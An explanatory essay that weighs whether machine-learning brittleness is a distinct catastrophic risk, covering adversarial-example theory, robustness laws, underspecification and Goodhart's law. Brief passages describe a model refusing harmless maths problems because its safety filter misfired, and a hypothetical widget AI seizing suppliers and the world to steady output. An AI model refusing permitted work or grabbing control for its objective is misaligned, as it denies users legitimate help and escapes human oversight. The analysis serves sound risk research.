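# Whether the brittleness of machine-learning systems is a distinct source of catastrophic risk

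## What brittleness is and what the argument claims

Brittleness is the tendency of a system that performs well under familiar conditions to fail badly when conditions change slightly. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, are prone to it. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) documents a clear case in models that answer questions about pictures. People often put a few worked examples before a question, expecting them to help, but in three small, freely available models they lowered accuracy. The first example accounted for 86 to 100 per cent of the fall, averaged over three tasks, and adding more, up to sixteen in one model, made little further difference. The answers stayed well formed, so a user glancing at them would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

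This is a sharp failure, in which a small change causes a large drop in performance, with little or no decline beforehand to warn of it. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering show something similar. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing the first word of that reasoning, for example from "Okay" to "To", can shift accuracy considerably on standard sets of mathematics problems.

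In experiments like these, a sharp failure produces a wrong answer. It is much harder to determine whether the same kind of failure could cause a global disaster in systems that control more, and discussing that requires a few more terms.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can cause a failure without anyone intending one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools: a database returns its columns in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" where others write "cancel my subscription". An adversarial input is one that someone chooses to make a system fail, such as a photograph with faint, carefully computed alterations that lead an image classifier to mislabel it. Robustness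 is how well a system maintains its performance under distribution shift or adversarial inputs. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and measure robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before, capped at 1.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. Rabanser and colleagues call this property consistency and use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness and several other properties. They measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents both have an average accuracy of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so every *p* is 1 or 0 and it scores 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so with enough runs every *p* is close to ½ and it scores about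 0. The consistent agent may still be brittle, since it can fail on the same odd input every time.

### Why a good average says little about rare cases

Brittleness comes partly from how neural networks are trained. A network starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. A training program gives it an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over millions or billions of examples reduces the average error over the training data. A kind of case that makes up one example in 100,000 barely affects that average, and a kind that is missing from the data doesn't affect it at all, so a network can get either entirely wrong and still have a low average error.

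Ordinary testing is also likely to miss the one-in-100,000 case. A test of 10,000 items from the same source has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no instance of it, but a system that handles a million requests a day will encounter about ten.

Engineers in older fields deal with this by setting targets for the rare event itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that reliability, in their broad sense, improved only a little while accuracy rose.

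### Expert systems and the digger wasp

The complaint that AI systems are brittle predates modern machine learning. In the early 1980s, some of the most impressive AI programs were expert systems, collections of rules that programmers wrote to capture a specialist's knowledge. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

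McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, it outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians and did about as well as specialists. Yet its rules contained no representation of doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy noted that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. He also expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, so the program was tolerable because a physician read its advice. When given a bacterium that scientists came to understand only after the program was finished, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This kind of failure is much less worrying,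 because the user learns at once that the program cannot help.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) traced brittleness to problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They observed that people faced with unforeseen problems fall back on increasingly general knowledge, including common sense and analogies from distant fields. To fix brittleness, they proposed writing this general knowledge down in a vast collection of facts and rules of thumb, which they expected to spend a decade building. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of the same project, lists truisms that expert systems lacked, such as that water makes things wet and that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

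Today's language models have absorbed a great deal of such knowledge, so the diagnosis of the 1980s does not directly apply to them. They still have trouble recognising their limits, possibly more than the earlier systems did. A trained network computes some output for nearly any input, and unless it has been trained to abstain, it is more likely to produce the equivalent of MYCIN's cholera advice than an "unrecognized response".

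Automaton-like failure means carrying on with a learned or programmed routine when a person would notice that it no longer makes sense. The usual example is the female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the threshold of her burrow, goes inside to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the threshold and went in to look again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. A popular book on the brain retold the story in 1963 and compared the behaviour to a computer's subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the anecdote for some thirty years.

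The anecdote is shaky. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the field studies and found that many wasps break the loop. Fabre himself had come across another colony whose wasps, after a few rounds, seized the cricket and took it straight in. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann displaced the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. She also thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Some wasps do sometimes fail like automata, but one striking demonstration is weak evidence of how often a failure occurs, and a routine that looks senseless may have a purpose the experimenter missed. The same caution applies to stories about absurd mistakes by AI systems.

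### The argument in four premises

The case that brittleness could lead to catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Learned systems fail sharply, in ways that people do not foresee.
2. Advanced systems will still do so.
3. People will give these systems tasks in which one failure, or many failures at once, is catastrophic.
4. People will not catch the failure in time.

The argument concludes that brittleness could cause a catastrophe. This follows only if the premises are all true of the same event. The conclusion does not follow if systems fail unpredictably in customer service but work reliably in the few places where failure would be a disaster.

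Premise 1 has the most direct support. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that earlier work leaves little doubt that small, harmless-looking changes can substantially alter a language model's behaviour. But in most of those tests, the change also affects what else the task requires, such as background knowledge or the ability to ignore distractions, so it is hard to tell whether the operation under test is itself brittle or some surrounding skill failed. This distinction may not matter to someone affected by the failure, but it matters for premise 2, because better models might acquire the surrounding skills and no longer have the problem.

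The evidence for premise 2 is mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the form of problems from a hard American mathematics competition in 13 ways. Two openly available models with strong scores on the original problems, Nemotron-7B and a version of Qwen3, lost 53 and 47 per cent of accuracy on average, and some open models fell to zero on particular changes. The leading closed models mostly kept their accuracy, which counts against the premise. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which had an average drop of 52 per cent because it refused to answer, not because its reasoning failed. The paper suggests that its safety filters may have mistaken the scrambled symbols for an attack. If so, the brittle part was a safeguard, meaning a trained refusal, filter, monitor or procedure intended to stop a system from causing harm. Refusing a mathematics problem is harmless, but a safeguard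 that misfires on unfamiliar input is still failing under distribution shift. Together with the slow gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured, this suggests that greater capability removes some brittleness but not all of it. Neither result shows what much more advanced systems will do.

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about people and institutions, so no accuracy benchmark can settle them. In premise 3, "many failures at once" refers to common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger. Copies of a single model are an obvious candidate because they have the same weights. MYCIN's cholera advice was harmless so long as a physician read it first. Premise 4 is that, in the cases that matter, nobody will check the output first, or whoever does will be too slow or too trusting.

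### What "distinct" requires

Even if all four premises hold, brittleness might be dangerous without being a *distinct* source of risk. It would have to pass three tests.

For brittleness to be a distinct source of catastrophic risk, the harm must arise without misaligned goals or malicious users. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. This requirement excludes most adversarial inputs, because someone who exploits a system's brittleness by crafting an input to cause a disaster is misusing the system.

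Next, harm that arises in this way must be able to reach catastrophic size. A long record of small accidents would not be enough.

Finally, the harm must call for different remedies. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* objected that a classification of risks should say how the remedies for each type differ, and that seems right. A separate label for brittleness adds little if work on a system's aims, or restrictions on who may use it, would also deal with the problem, but it is useful if the remedy is backup systems of different design or limits on what any single system may control.

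Whether brittleness is a distinct source of risk depends largely on how broadly the neighbouring categories are defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, and treats accidents as an amplifier that makes the others worse. It has no separate category for brittleness. But at one point it also describes misalignment as AI systems "behaving unexpectedly", which would cover almost any malfunction. MYCIN's cholera advice was unexpected, but it would be odd to say that the program was pursuing an unintended aim. If misalignment covers only the pursuit of unintended aims, the question stays open.

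The answer may also depend on the size of the disaster. A global catastrophe is sudden harm on a world scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. (Grey and Segerie use a much higher threshold, the death of about a tenth of the world's population.) An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a claim of extinction needs its own justification. People live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so one has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The case for existential risk seems weaker for brittleness than for misalignment. A malfunction can do enormous damage, but it does not work against survivors' efforts to rebuild, as a capable system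 with its own aims might.

### The "powerful black boxes" argument

A similar argument, "Powerful black boxes", is one of ten in AI Impacts' 2024 *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. It starts from the claim that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works. AI developers instead start with random systems and repeatedly modify them towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms of the finished systems. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The list names probable supporters for seven of the ten arguments, but none for this one.

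Both arguments begin with how developers make these systems, and neither assumes a machine that wants to harm anyone. The black-box argument concerns a lack of understanding of how a system works, whereas brittleness concerns how the system behaves, and either can occur without the other. MYCIN was brittle even though people could read its rules and it could explain its reasoning to a physician. Conversely, AI Impacts points out that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding the mechanisms involved. The black-box argument is also broader, because "undesired consequences" would include those of misaligned aims. It therefore cannot establish by itself that brittleness is a distinct risk.

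The list's main counterargument applies to both. Even if opacity makes AI more likely to be dangerous, the harms need not be large enough to threaten humanity. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) states more bluntly that the argument claims unusually high risks from the technology but does not address the scale of the effect. In medicine, the list's own comparison, an untested drug can easily kill the volunteers who take it, but no one concludes that drug trials endanger the species.

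The brittleness argument at least leaves room for an answer in premises 3 and 4, so it depends mostly on them. A model whose accuracy drops from near-perfect to zero when someone reformats a problem is evidence that sharp failures happen. For such a failure to cause millions of deaths, the task must have stakes that high, the failure must get past the backups, and there must be a reason why nobody steps in.

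## Theory: why small changes in input can cause large errors

Faint changes to a photograph can fool a neural network, and the cause bears on premise 2, that advanced systems will still fail sharply. If the cause is a mathematical limit, engineering will not remove the problem, but if it is current training methods or networks that are too small, later systems may not have the problem.

### Many small changes that add up

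The best-known explanation starts with a linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which determines the label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that such a model is easy to fool if it has enough inputs.

Suppose a linear model reads an image of 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model's weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then moves the score in the same direction, by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, so all 10,000 together move it by 1.0. If she raised or lowered each pixel at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out. The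 total would typically be about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, assuming the weights are all of similar size.

In general, with *n* inputs, an average weight size *m* and a change of ε to each input, an aligned change moves the score by ε*mn* and a random one by about ε*m*√*n*. The aligned change is therefore √*n* times as effective, which is why the problem is much worse for images than for short lists of numbers. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the attacker could move the score by only 0.01 rather than 1.0. A shift of 1.0 can reverse many decisions only if many ordinary images score within 1.0 of the point where the label changes.

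Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They calculated how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increased the error. This method needs little computation, and it fooled a wide variety of networks. It also worked on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s and 7s apart, raising its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, so the weakness doesn't require a deep network.

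The linear account also explains why one altered image often causes errors in several models. Models that learn the same task tend to acquire similar weights, even from separate training data, so a change that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with the others'. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that a backup model may be exposed to common-cause failure with the model it backs up, even if its developer trained it separately.

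*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear account's main assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear: they behave as one linear model in one region of inputs and as another in the next. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region on the straight line between the two and found many, typically more than on a line of the same length in a random direction. Similar slopes across these regions would still have supported the explanation, but on average the slopes differed from the one at the original image by more than 250 per cent.

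The arithmetic is therefore right for linear models but incomplete for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues did not consider the weakness inevitable. They noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that resists small changes, but that ordinary training does not favor learning one.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they use faint patterns in images that help to predict the label but that people don't perceive. On this view, training to reduce average error leads networks to rely on these patterns. An attacker who alters the patterns removes evidence that is useful on ordinary images.

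In their main experiment, they altered images slightly so that an existing network mislabelled each one, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats. Yet the new network classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the categories. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial input works this way.

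If such patterns are useful, a classifier that gives them up should lose some accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. In a version of their example, one strong input, equal to +1 or −1, matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time. Each of 10,000 weak inputs is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is shifted by 0.03 towards the correct label. The average of the weak inputs has the same shift but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who moves every weak input by 0.06 towards the wrong label reverses the shift and makes this classifier wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem implies that, in this setting,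 any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered data falls to 19 per cent or less under attack.

The theorem assumes that the robust evidence is less accurate than the fragile evidence. That can't be entirely true of photographs, since people label them accurately and are rarely misled by faint alterations. So an accurate and robust classifier for everyday images seems possible, even if developers don't yet know how to train one.

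A newer theory is that these errors come from how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so it packs them into overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose it packs 1,000 features into 100 dimensions at random. Any two directions then overlap by about 0.08 on average, so each feature slightly affects the readings of the others. If someone moves every other feature up or down by 0.01, whichever raises the reading of an absent feature, that reading rises by about 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.8, where 1 would mean the feature was fully present. As in the linear account, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features inside the network.

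Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial inputs. In toy models, reducing superposition increased robustness, and training for robustness reduced superposition. They tested only the second effect in a real image classifier, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability comes mainly from very small models.

### Errors that are rare but close by

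Another argument does not depend on the details of networks. Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed in 2018 that if the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier with even a tiny error rate has errors near almost every point. For a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier that is wrong about one point in 1,000, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.03, whereas two random points are about 1.4 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion raises this limit only to about 0.06. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area is close to any boundary that divides it in half, so most of the sphere is near even a very small region.

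In the same year, Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended this kind of result to other distributions, provided the data are not too concentrated in a small part of the space. Real photographs may well fail that condition, since they make up a tiny and highly structured fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. The argument also applies to any classifier, including a person. Since people make some errors too, either everyday images are too concentrated for the theorem to imply much, or there are faint alterations nobody has found that would fool people.

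These results mean that errors are much easier to find deliberately, but no more common. A system can be wrong on only one input in a billion even if every other input is close to an error.

### When the training data leave the answer open

The explanations so far mostly involve an attacker, so the resulting harm would count as misuse. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a cause that requires no attacker. They called it underspecification, meaning that many different networks fit the training data equally well but behave differently in new conditions.

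Suppose that in one hospital's records, every scan of an ill patient shows both a lesion and a small mark left by the emergency department's scanner. A network could rely on the lesion, the mark or some mixture, and its error would be the same on all data from that hospital. Which solution it learns may depend on its random initial weights. If another hospital's scanner leaves no mark, a network that relies on the lesion still works, but one that relies on the mark misses most of the ill patients. This failure occurs because the first hospital's data don't distinguish between the solutions, not because the developers chose the wrong objective.

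D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of image, language and medical models that differed in little more than the random seed. Within a group, the models did about equally well on ordinary tests but diverged when the test conditions changed, for example when eye photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. This account is the most relevant to brittleness as a distinct risk, because it explains how a system can pass its tests and then fail by accident. But the finding is about particular systems, and there is no theorem on how often the differences matter or how large they can be.

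### How large a smooth network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network that is too small can't both fit its data closely and be smooth. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. If this constant is low, a small change in input can't cause a large change in output. A model generally needs about *n* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit *n* examples, but about *n* × *d* to fit them smoothly, where *d* is the number of values in each example. A model with *p* parameters that fits the data closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(*nd*/*p*). For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, *nd* is about 47 million, so a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least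 the order of 28.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose that the labels are coin tosses, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L*. In high dimensions a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost every input, so the chance that it fits all *n* random labels is at most about *e* to the power −*nd*/*L*². A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e* to the power *p* meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of these to be likely to fit, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*². This means *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*), which is the law.

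The theorem has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent, and their inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry (or from a mixture of such distributions). This means that any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs.
- The labels contain some genuine noise.
- The model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, so it has memorised some of the noise.
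- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes to them have limited effects on the output.

The result assumes that the model memorises noise, but developers can stop training before it does. The strength of the result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, but its bound loses the factor *d* and becomes √(*n*/*p*), which no longer requires more parameters than examples. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, kept the factor under weaker conditions, including one in which the inputs are not independent.

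The law should not be read as a forecast for a particular network. Peter gives explicit constants, but they are large, and he did not try to optimise them. For a fit 0.1 below the noise level, his basic theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only when *nd* is more than 26 million times *p*. Bubeck and Sellke did compare the law with real data, though they called the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained models of the time had between 100 million and a billion.

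The law is fairly good news on premise 2, because it identifies an obstacle that larger models can overcome. But the required model size grows with the amount of training data, and a model that meets the requirement may still not be robust. Peter reviews work on one simple type of network, trained on high-dimensional data, that stays non-robust no matter how many parameters it has.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

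Even when a smooth and accurate network exists, developers may have no way to find it. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen prove in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* that for some problems such a network exists but no training algorithm can reliably compute it, even one that makes random choices.

A problem can have a solution that no algorithm can reliably compute with accuracy. For example, suppose we want the numbers *x* and *y* that make |*x*| + |*y*| as small as possible, subject to *x* + *ay* = 1. If *a* is slightly below 1, the answer is (1, 0). If *a* is slightly above 1, the answer is very close to (0, 1). Suppose also that an algorithm can read as many decimal places of *a* as it needs but never gets the exact value. If the digits so far are 1.0000, it can't determine which side of 1 the number is on, and at some point it has to stop and answer.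 It can guarantee a rough answer by giving the midpoint (½, ½), but it can't guarantee an accurate one.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen reach a similar result. They construct problems for which no algorithm can compute a network correct to, for example, five digits with probability above one half, although an algorithm can achieve four digits with enough data and three with very little. They assume that the algorithm works with finite-precision data, as all computers do, and that it must succeed on every problem in a specified class. In the University of Cambridge's account of the work, Antun says that "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network".

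The result applies to particular classes of problem in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. It doesn't show that face recognition or language modelling is among them, or that the unattainable digit would matter in practice. The researchers' summary, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, stresses that AI is reliable in some areas with some methods. They also built networks for medical imaging that are provably accurate and stable under suitable assumptions.

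*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related theorem that is closer to everyday practice. For many simple classification problems, any procedure that trains a piecewise-linear network of a fixed architecture will produce one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. The theorem depends on the architecture being fixed in advance. According to the paper, stability requires letting the network's dimensions vary, so the theorem counts against a common way of training networks but does not rule out others.

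### The claim of "dense catastrophes"

The preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) goes much further. It claims that every useful universal approximator must contain dense catastrophic failures, and that perfect alignment of such systems is therefore impossible. A universal approximator is a type of model that, given enough components, can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Most neural networks qualify. Failures are dense if every region, however small, contains one. The theorem would prove premise 2 if it were correct, but each of its three main arguments fails.

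Yao's argument for networks in general relies on the claim that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, for which he cites a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney. But Whitney's theorem is about smooth maps from one plane to another, and it implies nearly the opposite. A typical map of this kind has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points. Most small regions contain neither, so the singularities aren't dense. The map also doesn't jump at a fold. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*) has a fold along the line *x* = 0, and near that line a small change in *x* barely changes the output.

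Another flaw in the argument is that what a type of model can represent doesn't determine what a particular model does. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, including very jagged ones, but the output of the polynomial *f*(*x*) = *x* changes only as much as its input. Yao replies that useful tasks are themselves catastrophic, and cites the existence of adversarial inputs as evidence. But an adversarial input changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same, so it is evidence of erratic behaviour in the network and not in the task.

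For piecewise-linear networks, Yao counts an input as catastrophic if it lies close to a boundary between two linear regions. The slope changes at such a boundary, but the output doesn't jump. For example, the function that returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged has a boundary at 0, where moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. Yao calculates from his criterion that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, so even one neuron would be far over the limit.

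The formula behind that calculation is also wrong. For example, a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 neurons has boundaries made up of at most 100 straight lines. On a disc of radius 1, the points within 0.001 of those lines cover at most about 13 per cent of the area, but Yao's formula gives practically 100 per cent.

Yao's preprint never formally defines "catastrophe", but in the numerical part of the argument it refers to a change of slope, which is neither a discontinuity nor harm. In catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies systems whose resting state changes suddenly when some quantity passes a threshold, the word has an established meaning that doesn't involve damage either. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies this theory to AI and has to add the harm by assumption. He sets the loss to zero below the threshold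 and, above it, lets the loss increase with the size of the jump. His proof assumes that the new resting state is enormous, but in his worked example it starts close to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found adversarial inputs in broad, continuous regions along certain directions, rather than scattered through the space like the rational numbers among the reals. Even if Yao were right about density, it would imply little about frequency. The rational numbers are dense, but the chance that a random real number is rational is zero. Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe.

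### How often such inputs arise, and how much harm they do

The sound theorems don't establish how often small changes cause large errors either. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, and that a model can fit its data while its average slope is extremely small. Such a model might behave smoothly on almost every input it receives.

In the linear example, a shift of 1.0 is about 100 times the typical effect of random noise, so such noise will essentially never produce it. But many real changes are not random in this way. A dimmer lamp, for example, darkens all the pixels together. If every pixel drops by 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 times the sum of the weights. This shift can be anything from zero, if positive and negative weights balance, to 1.0, if they all have the same sign. The effect of an ordinary change therefore depends on the weights that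 training produced, and one has to measure it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur did something close to this for a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. They calculated its output at every point along chosen lines through the possible positions of an approaching plane, whereas earlier researchers had checked only a sample of points. In one head-on approach, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice, missed by the earlier sample, in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". They also found a sizeable area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left, and neither finding involved altered inputs.

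Even so, how often the bad advice would appear depends on how often planes fly through that area. Whether it would cause a collision depends on the distance between the planes, the time left to correct the turn and whether the pilot follows the advice. A network's output can change just as steeply when it misreads a digit as when it advises a turn towards another plane, so a Lipschitz constant doesn't measure how harmful an error would be.

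## Theory: why formally stated objectives fail at extremes

A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its objective specifies. An objective is a rule for scoring results, and an optimiser is a system that searches for the result with the highest score. Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they usually give the system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. An optimiser may pursue the proxy until it ruins something the proxy leaves out. This kind of failure tends to get worse as the system becomes more capable, even though it can look like brittleness from outside.

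### What happens to the things an objective omits

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is disastrous if people care about one of them. The extreme values arise when the variables compete for the same resource.

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water, with *a* units going to crops and *b* to drinking, and the true value of a split is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*). The logarithms mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A system that maximises ln(*a*) alone moves down this table:

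| Crops (*a*) | Drinking (*b*) | Proxy, ln(*a*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.3026 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.9120 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.4998 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.5951 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.6051 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.6052 | −4.61 |

Raising the proxy also raises the true value until the split is even, then lowers it. Most of the loss comes at the end, when the proxy barely rises. Going from 99 units to 99.99 adds 0.01 to the proxy but takes 4.6 off the true value, which keeps falling without limit as *b* approaches zero. Tracking the true value would have given some warning of this, but the proxy alone would have shown steady improvement.

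The size of the loss depends on the form of the true value and on any limits placed on the system. If the true value were *a* + *b*, it would be 100 at every split, so ignoring drinking water would not reduce it. If the true value were unchanged but a rule reserved 10 units for drinking, the system would stop at 90/10, where the true value is only about 1 below its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the general conditions for this failure. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world but can't have unlimited amounts of all of them. She gives a robot an objective that covers only some. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

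Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes her utility below any level you name:

- A large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When the first condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the robot maximises while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, every unit of each attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero. The reservoir example meets these requirements, apart from the technicality that logarithms are defined only for positive numbers.

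Diminishing returns are common, so the second condition is harder to judge. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, a content-ranking system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. With these numbers, the best possible total is 20 and a system that fully maximises the proxy still reaches about 14, so the loss is substantial but limited.

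Russell's claim is also less obvious when the objective is a moderate amount of something. The online post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI whose target is 15 widgets and whose loss is the square of any deviation from that target. Because production fluctuates, the average loss equals the variance of production plus the squared difference between average production and 15. The AI can therefore gain by making production unnaturally steady, perhaps by taking control of its suppliers, and the post argues that this leads back to taking control of the world. That conclusion seems too quick, because if ordinary methods keep the average at 15 with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss is 4, and perfect control would reduce it by only 4 points. Extreme measures make sense only if their drawbacks are left out of the objective and the AI keeps searching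 for ever smaller gains.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies often fail when people rely on them to make decisions. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so a high score is partly luck. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with the same spread, an option that scores 4 above average on the proxy is on average only 2 above average on the goal. Choosing high scores still helps, but less than the scores suggest.
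- Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, because the two were related only indirectly. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.
- Extremal: optimisation moves into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

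The extremal kind is the most relevant to catastrophe, and it has two forms. In the first, the proxy was always an approximation. Suppose the benefit of a dose *d* of a drug is *d* − 0.01*d*², but researchers have tested only doses up to 5. In that range, "benefit equals dose" is off by at most 5 per cent of the dose. At a dose of 100 the benefit is zero, and at 150 it is −75. In the second, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way.

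*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. Extremal failures involve a kind of distribution shift, but the optimiser causes it by seeking out unusual cases, whereas a brittle system usually runs into them by accident.

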